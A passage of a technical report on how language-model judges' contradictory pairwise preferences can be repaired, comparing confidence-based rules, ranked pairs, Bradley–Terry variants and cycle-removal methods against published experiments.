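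Deleting b over a breaks one cycle, but b, c and d still form another, so d over b must be deleted too. This removes all the cycles but leaves no preference between a and b, so either could come first. The notes also describe an alternative, which is to reverse the weakest preferences instead of deleting them. Reversing the same two gives the ranking a, b, c, d.

Neither version does well here, because every cycle in the example includes the preference for d over b. Reversing that preference gives the ranking b, a, c, d, which keeps the other five. Whatever the exact ratings are, this ranking is more likely than a, b, c, d, because it overrules only one of the two preferences that a, b, c, d overrules. Working up from the least confident judgement meant dropping b over a before it was clear whether this was necessary.

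A voting method called ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, avoids this by taking the preferences from strongest to weakest and accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts the first four, rejects d over b, and accepts b over a. In a single cycle of three, it accepts the two strongest verdicts and rejects the weakest, as the weakest-link rule does.

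Ranked pairs never weighs several weak verdicts against a strong one. It returns 4, 1, 2, 3 for both the stated and the recalibrated ratings in the table, because 4 over 1 comes before 2 over 4 and 3 over 4 in both columns. It is guaranteed to agree with the likelihood calculation only when each verdict's log-odds exceed the total for all the weaker verdicts, and a language model's ratings are usually much too close together to meet that condition. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the percentages are accurate enough for their log-odds to be added. If nobody has calibrated the judge on similar comparisons, ranked pairs is the more cautious option, though it still relies on the order of the ratings and needs a way to break ties.

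Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. An exact method is fast on small sets of items, taking 0.44 seconds for 18 items in Liu, Chen and Yan's tests. But its running time more than doubles with each extra item, so a list of fifty households would need an approximation.

It isn't clear that the weights help much in practice. Liu, Chen and Yan took groups of seven similar chatbots and counted how often each one beat each of the others on five questions, according to an automatic judge. About 35% of the 3,600 sets of results contained a cycle. On those sets, a method that used the size of the log-odds scored about 0.001 higher than a matching method that used only their direction, where a score of 1 means agreeing with every preference. Stated confidence might do better or worse, because these log-odds came from counts of wins and the cycles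 came from adding up results across questions, as in Condorcet's paradox.

Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, compared feedback arc sets with other ranking methods on simulated comparisons. When the data came from a model in which each item has a score, as in Bradley–Terry, the feedback arc set did visibly worse than the other methods, and it got worse as the number of items grew. When the data came from a model based on distance from one true ranking, counting only which item won each pair worked better than weighting by the number of wins. The weights were counts, not log-odds, so this isn't a direct test of the formula above, but it does show that the best method depends on how the mistakes arise.

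Using shares instead of log-odds can change which verdicts to overrule. Suppose the penalty for overruling a verdict with probability $p$ is the difference between the two sides, $p-(1-p)$. The penalty for overruling one verdict at 90% is then 0.8, the same as for overruling two at 70%. With log-odds, the penalty is larger for the single verdict, because the log-odds at 90% are about 2.6 times those at 70%, while the difference is only twice as large.

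Confidence ratings could be useful even if they only break ties. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* looks for the consistent rankings that need the fewest changes to a set of preferences, without using confidence ratings. Over every possible pattern of preferences among five items, including patterns with gaps and two-way preferences, only 9.9% had a single best repair, and the average number of best repairs was 9.4. Complete sets of pairwise verdicts allow fewer ties, but a lone cycle of three always has three equally good repairs. Confidence ratings could be used to choose between tied repairs without overriding the evidence from the other verdicts.

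### Whether the premises hold

The premise that there is one true ranking can be false, as in the dice example, and the formula does not detect when it is. It would still return a ranking and a probability if given verdicts about the dice.

If there is outside evidence, the calculation doesn't have to assume that all rankings are equally likely beforehand. It can multiply each ranking's likelihood by its prior probability. In the opening example, A, B, C is 2.67 times as likely as C, A, B with equal prior probabilities. If the user already thought C, A, B more than 2.67 times as likely as A, B, C, perhaps because C came from a much better writer, C, A, B would be chosen instead.

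A more serious difficulty is that the ratings may carry information about the ranking. Suppose that a judge's accuracy follows a Bradley–Terry model and that the judge is perfectly calibrated, stating its exact accuracy on every pair. It prefers A to B at 90%, B to C at 80% and C to A at 69%. The odds are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2.25 to 1, and $4 \times 2.25 = 9$. In this model, the pair with the highest odds is the pair furthest apart, so C is between A and B. The true ranking is either A, C, B or B, C, A.

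If the true order is A, C, B, the judge has made two mistakes, and the chance of these verdicts is $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.31$. If it is B, C, A, the judge has made one mistake, and the chance is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.69$. Both are about 0.055. Each verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so each has about a one-half probability of being wrong, including the one at 90%. The weakest-link rule returns A, B, C, which is not one of the two possible orders.

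The result is less extreme if the judge's noise is normally distributed. When neighbouring items are one standard deviation apart, 60% of cycles contain mistakes on both close pairs, and the other 40% contain a single mistake on the distant pair. A low confidence rating is then some evidence of a mistake, but the best repair is to reverse the two least confident verdicts instead of just one.

So the rule needs confidence ratings that depend on the particular verdict, for example on whether the judge overlooked a fact, and not only on how far apart the items are. The strongest reason to doubt the rule comes from tests by Xia and colleagues, which suggest that stated confidence depends mostly on the question, not the answer. Those tests used factual questions, and nobody seems to have run the same test on preference cycles.

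Verdicts are not independent when they share a cause, such as position bias. Suppose a judge always picks the item it sees first. If the prompts show the pairs as A and B, B and C, then C and A, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. If the last prompt shows A before C instead, the same judge produces the consistent ranking A, B, C. Both results depend on presentation order rather than quality, so the lowest of the three confidence ratings doesn't usefully identify a mistake. Averaging over both orders first, as described earlier, removes this cause.

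Other shared causes may produce no cycle. A judge that overrates C because it is long will tend to favour C over both A and B. Its verdicts are wrong in the same direction, so they still fit a ranking, and methods that look for contradictions will not find the error.

The last premise is that each verdict is right with a known probability above one half. Resolving a single cycle requires only the order of these probabilities, but some verdicts may not reach one half. In the study by Shaik and colleagues, when small judges reversed a verdict, the original was right only about half the time. The log-odds of such a verdict are about zero, whatever confidence the judge stated, so overruling it is about as likely to fix an error as to introduce one. A verdict that reverses should therefore be dropped before a stable one, even if the stable one has a lower stated confidence.

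## Experiments that use confidence to repair contradictions

No published experiment seems to have tested the weakest-link rule directly. To do so, researchers could ask a judge to compare every pair in a large set of items with a known order, such as cities by population, and to state its confidence in each verdict. They could then find the cycles and check how often the verdict with the lowest confidence in each cycle is wrong.

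Such a test does not need to be large. When a cycle contains one mistake, picking one of its three judgements at random finds the mistake a third of the time. If picking the judgement with the lowest confidence rating found it half the time, about 65 independent cycles would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fifty cities have 19,600 triples, so even a judge that produced cycles in only 1% of them would produce 196, though cycles that share a pair of cities are not independent.

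Existing experiments give only indirect evidence on whether stated confidence helps repair preference cycles, because most use token probabilities or votes instead, and some repair other kinds of contradiction. A repaired system may also do better because it asks more questions, draws on outside facts or cancels a bias, so isolating the effect of confidence requires a comparison that holds these factors fixed.

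### Solvers that flip the cheapest beliefs

The idea of using confidence to settle contradictions predates the current generation of model judges. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) put yes-or-no questions about animals and plants to Macaw, a question-answering model that outputs a confidence score with each answer. A separate program, called a solver, then flipped answers to make them fit a set of rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", while trying to keep the total penalty as low as possible. Each flipped answer added a penalty proportional to the model's confidence in it, and each rule that the answers still broke added another.

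Suppose the model answers that a poodle is a dog, with confidence 0.9, and that a poodle has no tail, with confidence 0.6. Keeping both answers breaks the rule that dogs have tails, which carries a penalty of 0.8. Flipping the first answer carries a penalty of 0.9 and flipping the second carries a penalty of 0.6, so the solver flips the second and concludes that a poodle has a tail. For a single contradiction, this is the same as the weakest-link rule, except that the solver keeps both answers when breaking the rule they violate carries the smallest penalty.

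When there are several contradictions, these penalties can favour a different repair than log-odds would. In the earlier choice between overruling one answer at 90% and two at 70%, the solver would flip the 90% answer, because the penalty is 0.9 rather than 1.4. Converting the ratings to log-odds first would avoid this discrepancy when applying the design to preference cycles.

Kassner and colleagues report that the solver, combined with a second mechanism that reminded the model of its earlier answers, made the answers more consistent and more accurate than the model's raw answers. But the raw answers used neither the confidence weights nor the rules, and the rules themselves add a lot of information. They came from ConceptNet and WordNet, two databases of general knowledge, and the researchers tuned their weights for accuracy on 1,072 labelled facts. A comparison with a solver that applied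 the same penalty to every flipped answer would have isolated the effect of confidence. Transitivity is a much weaker rule than these. If there is a true order, transitivity implies that a cycle contains a mistake, but it doesn't favour any of the possible rankings.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a later system that uses reasons generated by the model instead of outside rules. REFLEX prompts the model to generate reasons for each possible answer to a question, then reasons for those reasons, and to say whether it accepts each one. The resulting networks averaged more than 350 nodes per question. The model's raw confidence scores tended to cluster near 0 and 1, so the researchers rescaled them before passing the network to a solver.

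In one of their examples, the weakest-link rule fails where a larger network of beliefs succeeds. Asked which animal gives live birth, the model accepted the claim for both giraffes and spiders, and it was more confident about spiders. The weakest-link rule would have dropped the claim about giraffes, leaving the wrong answer. However, the model also accepted that spiders don't give live birth, that mammals do, and that a giraffe is a mammal. The solver took these related beliefs into account and rejected the claim about spiders.

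Across three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points "without harming overall answer accuracy". The gain in consistency was almost guaranteed, because the solver's task is to minimise contradictions. Accuracy is the better test of whether the solver flipped the right beliefs, and the claim is only that it did not fall. The results probably differ from BeliefBank's partly because REFLEX's rules came from the same model as its beliefs, so they added no outside facts.

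### Two opposite verdicts on one pair

The experiment closest to a direct test involves contradictions between two verdicts rather than three. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. One method took the judge's top verdict in each order and declared a tie if the two disagreed. Another averaged the token probabilities from the two orders and chose the answer the average favoured.

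When a verdict reverses, averaging gives the same result as the weakest-link rule. Suppose a judge prefers A at 90% in one order and B at 70% in the other. The average probability for A is (0.9 + 0.3)/2, or 0.6, so the more confident verdict, A, wins. When the two orders agree, both methods give the same winner. They also use the same two queries, so any difference in accuracy comes from using the probabilities on reversed pairs.

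The paper doesn't report how often the more confident of two opposite verdicts was right, but its accuracy figures set limits on it. Let $M$ be the accuracy when reversed pairs count as ties, worth half a point each, and $M'$ the accuracy after averaging. Let $r$ be the share of pairs that reverse, and $a$ the share of those on which the more confident verdict is right. Then

$$M' - M = r\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad r \le 2(1-M).$$

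The second part holds because every reversed pair costs half a point. Combining the two gives

$$a \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{M'-M}{2(1-M)} \quad \text{if } M' > M,$$

and the same expression is an upper limit if averaging reduces accuracy. The table applies this to two sets of comparisons, MT-Bench and the Chat Hard category of RewardBench. All the judges wrote a short explanation before their verdict.

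| Comparisons | Judge | Reversals as ties | Averaged | More confident verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o | 86.3% | 87.3% | at least 54% |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 80.0% | at least 58% |
| MT-Bench | Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 73.5% | at least 73% |
| MT-Bench | Prometheus 2 7B | 51.5% | 75.4% | at least 75% |
| Chat Hard | GPT-4o | 76.4% | 76.6% | at least 50% |
| Chat Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 50.0% | at most 48% |
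| Chat Hard | Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 39.3% | at most 38% |
| Chat Hard | Prometheus 2 7B | 51.0% | 44.3% | at most 43% |

On MT-Bench, the more confident verdict was usually right, and for the two weakest judges it was right at least about three-quarters of the time. These comparisons were fairly clear, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 cases where the human raters were unanimous. On Chat Hard, the more confident verdict was right less than half the time for all three small judges. If preference cycles come mostly from difficult comparisons, this is a bad sign for the weakest-link rule.

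The position effect described earlier explains both results. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders, its log-odds are $b+d$ for A and $b-d$ for B, where $b$ is the effect of being shown first and $d$ is the judge's preference for A's content. Comparing the two cancels $b$ and leaves only the content preference. On MT-Bench that preference was mostly correct. On Chat Hard, Mistral's averaged verdicts were right only 39.3% of the time, so its content preference was wrong more often than not. The probabilities show which answer the judge favours more strongly, but not whether it favours the wrong kind of answer.

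This cancellation works because both verdicts concern the same pair. The three verdicts in a preference cycle concern different pairs, each with its own position effect and difference in content, so comparing their confidence cancels nothing. The gains on MT-Bench are therefore good evidence for averaging over both orders, but much weaker evidence for using confidence to choose which of three different comparisons to overrule.

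Reasoning before the verdict also leaves less information about confidence. On MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.114 without reasoning to 0.012 with it, so GPT-4o was nearly certain of almost every verdict once it had written an explanation. Llama's fell from 0.331 to 0.186. Stated confidence might remain more informative than token probability after reasoning, but Wang and colleagues didn't collect it.

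Using confidence to choose a winner can also hide the remaining doubt. When Llama could declare a tie, averaging before taking the top verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, but its mean squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265 because the method recorded each winner as certain. Keeping the average as a graded preference gave practically the same accuracy, 73.2%, and an error of 0.222. It is better to record a 60% preference as 60% than as a certain win, especially if the verdict will go into a larger ranking.

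### Fewer cycles and better rankings

Averaging also greatly reduced the number of inconsistent triples. Wang and colleagues measured this on MT-Bench, where six chatbots answer each question:

| Judge | Reasons first | Inconsistent triples, top verdicts | Inconsistent triples, averaged | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.6% | 0.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 2.2% | 0.3% | 85.9% |
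| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 23.4% | 4.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 21.8% | 2.3% | 76.5% |

Some of the drop from 23.4% to 4.0% comes from the disappearance of ties rather than the repair of cycles. The definition of a violation also covers ties. If A beats B, and B ties with C, then A has to beat C, and a tie between A and C counts as a violation. A judge that detects only large differences will produce such violations without contradicting itself. If the true qualities of A, C and B are 2, 1 and 0, and the judge calls any gap below 1.5 a tie, it will prefer A to B and tie both with C. Taking the top verdict in each order produces a tie whenever the verdict reverses with the order, as Llama's often does. Averaged probabilities rarely produce ties because they are almost never exactly equal.

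The same table shows that fewer cycles don't guarantee better judgements. With averaging, both judges were more accurate when they reasoned first, but they also had more inconsistent triples. For GPT-4o the increase was small, from about 10 triples to 22 if the rates cover all 3,200 triples that MT-Bench allows. Reasoning first doesn't always improve accuracy, since on RewardBench it lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%.

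If the judge scores each answer separately and the higher average score wins, cycles are impossible. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy on MT-Bench was 84.8% at best, compared with 87.3% for pairwise comparisons. Llama was more accurate with separate scores, at 81.5% compared with 80.0% for pairwise comparisons. A user therefore could not tell from the absence of cycles which method was more accurate.

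*TrustJudge* is a similar method. According to *Who can we trust?*, it identifies preference cycles in model judges' verdicts and uses probabilistic aggregation to reduce them. If it lowers the cycle rate, the resulting rankings also need to be checked for better agreement with a known order or with human raters.

### Rankings that use the size of each preference

A Bradley–Terry model can use either bare verdicts or probabilities, which *Who can we trust?* calls the hard and soft versions. The hard version counts a 60% preference as a full win. The soft version counts it as 0.6 of a win for one item and 0.4 for the other, so it uses confidence to resolve cycles without dropping any verdict.

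When every pair has been compared once, the soft version ranks items by their total share of wins. In the opening example, with A over B at 90%, B over C at 80% and C over A at 60%, the totals are 1.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.8 for C, so the ranking is A, B, C, the same as under the weakest-link rule. The hard version leaves all three tied.

The soft version and the weakest-link rule can produce different rankings. If the rating for B over C were 65% instead of 80%, the totals for A, B and C would be 1.3, 0.75 and 0.95. The soft version would then rank them A, C, B, overruling both of the weaker verdicts. This is the more sensible repair if low confidence mostly means that two items are close, as in the Bradley–Terry example in the previous section.

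*Who can we trust?* compares the two versions with human ratings on benchmarks such as SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The researchers first averaged the token probabilities over the two presentation orders for both versions, so the comparison tests only the effect of the preferences' size. They report that with a single judge, the hard version can give better rankings than the soft one on some criteria, which means that using the confidence figures made the ranking worse in those cases.

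Their explanation is that the probabilities often can't all come from a single set of scores. The soft version then has to compromise between incompatible numbers, which can put items in the wrong order. The hard version uses only which item each probability favours, and this is sometimes more reliable than the probability's size. This result is the best available evidence that confidence can add noise to a ranking, but it concerns token probability rather than self-reported confidence, and the researchers don't claim that the hard version always does better.

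Weights were more useful when they described whole judges. The paper's own method, BT-$\sigma$, combines several judges and gives judge $k$ a parameter $\sigma_k$:

$$P_k(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of item $i$. A large $\sigma_k$ means that the judge's probabilities respond weakly to differences between items, so the method gives its preferences less weight. The method estimates the scores and the parameters together, without human labels. It consistently ranked items better than averaging all the judges equally, and better than adjusting each judge's probabilities using labelled data.

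The estimated parameters also correlated strongly with how rarely each judge produced cycles. Counting cycles can therefore help to identify unreliable judges, even if it can't show which of their verdicts are unreliable. One weakness of the method is that it estimates a judge's reliability from how well its preferences fit a common ranking. If most of the judges overrate long answers, a judge that doesn't will appear unreliable.

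### Asking about the opposite verdict

Confidence ratings may be more informative if the model also has to rate the alternatives. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, noticed that a model that knows little about a topic will often accept whatever claim it sees. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method, DINCO, has the model generate rival claims, collects a confidence for each one in a separate request, and divides by the total:

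$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w_c\, f(c)\right)}$$

Here $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the original claim, and the sum runs over its rivals. The weight $w_c$ is close to 1 for a rival that contradicts the original claim and does not repeat another rival, and lower otherwise. With two incompatible birth years at 60% each, the total is 1.2 and both fall to 50%. If the total is below 1, the original claim's confidence does not change.

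DINCO then averages this figure with repeat agreement. Compared with the best alternative in each case, it reduced expected calibration error by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on long biographies. With ten calls to the model it did better than repeat agreement with 100, so the gain doesn't come only from asking more often. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use "verbalized confidence" for both a written percentage and the token probability of "Yes" when the model checks an answer, so not all of these gains come from stated confidence as this report uses the term.

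Calibration alone wouldn't help the weakest-link rule, but DINCO can also change the order of the ratings. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B gave about 24% of its wrong answers the highest possible confidence, so no cut-off could separate them from right answers with the same rating. After the adjustment, right answers in that group tended to rank above wrong ones. Recalibration with an increasing map would have left them tied, but DINCO also uses the model's reaction to the rival claims.

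The obvious alternative to a pairwise verdict is the opposite verdict. Suppose a judge gives 90% to "A is better than B" and, in a separate request, 60% to "B is better than A". These total 1.5, and dividing by that total lowers the first verdict to 60%. If the judge gives 80% to "B is better than C" and 10% to its opposite, the total is below 1 and the verdict stays at 80%. The adjustment therefore makes A over B the less confident of the two verdicts, when previously it was B over C. This method takes one extra request per pair.

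Nobody seems to have tried DINCO on preference cycles, and it might not work there. It works because models are too willing to accept claims about things they don't know. A judge comparing two summaries is given both, so its mistakes may have other causes. On Chat Hard, for example, a judge that firmly prefers the wrong answer would probably rate the opposite verdict low, so the adjustment would leave its confidence unchanged.

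### Cycles in causal graphs

Causal graphs are better than preferences for testing cycle repair in one respect. Arrows connect the variables from cause to effect, and the standard methods assume that no variable can indirectly cause itself. Under this assumption, every cycle contains an error, whereas a cycle of preferences may not.

*CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines three statistical algorithms with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments. The algorithms vote on whether an arrow connects two variables and in which direction. Where they disagree, the language model may also vote. If the finished graph contains a cycle, the system shows the language model any arrows in the cycle that won their votes by a small margin, and the model can reverse or remove them. If cycles remain when the model has no permitted changes left, the system removes the arrow with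 the weakest vote for its existence, repeating until no cycle is left.

The size of a "small" margin depends on how far the system trusts the language model. Suppose the algorithms favour one option by a margin of $m$ and the language model, whose vote has weight $\alpha$, favours the other. The language model wins if

$$\alpha > (1-\alpha)\,m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m < \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

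With $\alpha = 0.3$, the limit is 0.43. The language model could therefore overturn a two-to-one vote among equally reliable algorithms, which has a margin of 0.33, but not a unanimous vote.

To set $\alpha$, Peng and colleagues test the language model on up to 30 connections on which all the algorithms agree, treating the agreed answer as correct. On the largest network, with 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of pairs and were right about 99.6% of those. But these connections are probably easier than disputed ones. On two networks, letting the language model decide every disputed connection did worse than a majority vote of the algorithms, which the researchers take as a sign that the test overestimates the model's reliability on disputed cases. Calibrating a judge on easy pairs would similarly overestimate its reliability on the pairs that form cycles.

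CauTion made the fewest errors, or tied for the fewest, on all six networks. On the largest network it made 28 errors on average, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows. The best purely statistical method made 40, and the best competing method with a language model made 69. These results are for the whole system, and the experiments that remove parts of it never remove the cycle repair alone. The results therefore can't show whether the arrows with small margins were the wrong ones, or how many errors the repair fixed.

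This method also differs from the weakest-link rule. It takes its confidence from the algorithms' votes, and it sends an arrow with a low margin back to the language model to be re-examined instead of rejecting it. Preference cycles could be handled the same way, by giving the least confident comparison to a person or a stronger judge. Choosing the wrong comparison would then waste one query, which is less serious than overruling a correct verdict.

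ET-MCMC, one of the competing methods, keeps only the causal links that the language model reports with high confidence and passes them to a statistical algorithm as soft constraints. In tests by Peng and colleagues, it came close to the best statistical method on the smaller Insurance and Alarm networks, but on the largest network it made 95 errors, more than twice as many as the best statistical method. ET-MCMC differs from the other methods in several ways, so its confidence filter may not be the cause. Still, the result is no evidence that a model's reported confidence is enough to filter out its mistakes.

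### Repair without confidence

The method in *Voting with the Graph* is a useful baseline for confidence-based methods because it resolves cycles without confidence scores. Liu and colleagues use it to train language models. The model in training writes several answers to a question, a judge compares every pair, and the method turns the verdicts into rewards. It records each verdict only as a win, a loss or a tie, so a verdict the judge is nearly certain of counts the same as a guess.

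The method first builds a ranking. It puts answers with no losses at the front and answers with no wins at the back. If there are none of either, it takes the answer with the highest number of wins minus losses. It sets each placed answer aside and repeats the process using only the comparisons among the rest. Then it discards the verdicts that conflict with the ranking and rewards each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. This takes less than a millisecond for up to eight answers and needs no further queries, so extra queries can't explain any improvement.

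Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 1,000 user requests, with a third, Qwen3 32B, as the judge. Each row of the table compares their method with whichever of four other ways of computing rewards did best in that row. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Model trained | Benchmark | Before training | Best alternative | Cycle removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Arena-Hard | 49.1 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
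| Qwen3 14B | MT-Bench, first turn | 7.31 | 7.93 | 8.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | MT-Bench, second turn | 6.74 | 7.44 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3 14B | WritingBench | 7.95 | 8.44 | 8.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | Arena-Hard | 49.2 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | MT-Bench, first turn | 6.58 | 7.38 | 7.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | MT-Bench, second turn | 5.64 | 6.66 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | WritingBench | 7.65 | 8.39 | 8.37 |

Cycle removal came first in seven of the eight rows, but most of its leads are small. On Arena-Hard it led by 0.9 and 0.6 points, and the scores have standard deviations of about one point. The second-turn score of 7.54 has a standard deviation of 0.34, more than three times its lead. On the mathematics part of Arena-Hard, cycle removal was slightly behind the best alternative for the larger model and 1.6 points behind for the smaller one. Coming first in most rows is some evidence of a real benefit, though the rows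 for each model aren't independent.

These scores also measure the trained models' answers, not whether the repaired rankings were right. The evidence that the discarded verdicts were mostly wrong comes from the simulations described earlier, where errors were random by design. If a set of answers has no cycle, the method discards nothing and the reward is the same as wins minus losses. Any advantage over that count has to come from sets with cycles, which made up between 5% and 9% of sets of four for the judges that Liu and colleagues tested.

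If three answers form an isolated cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the pattern of wins gives no basis for ranking them. The method must still put one first, so it gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to answers that each have one win and one loss. Counting wins minus losses would give all three a reward of 0. This seems safer for training, because the judge's contradictory preferences then have no effect on the model.

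Larger sets can also leave ties. In the earlier four-item example, every verdict fits the order 1, 2, 3, 4 except for 4 over 1, so items 1 and 2 both have two wins and one loss. If the method happens to place item 1 first, it recovers the whole order and discards only the mistaken verdict. If it places item 2 first, it discards the correct verdict of 1 over 2. It must then discard at least one more verdict, which may or may not be the mistaken one, because the other three items form a cycle.

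Confidence ratings could break these ties without overriding what the other verdicts already determine. A researcher could test whether they help by running the method on items with a known order, breaking ties at random, by token probability or by stated confidence, and counting how many of the discarded verdicts were wrong under each rule. The queries and the structure would stay the same, so any difference would be due to the confidence figures.
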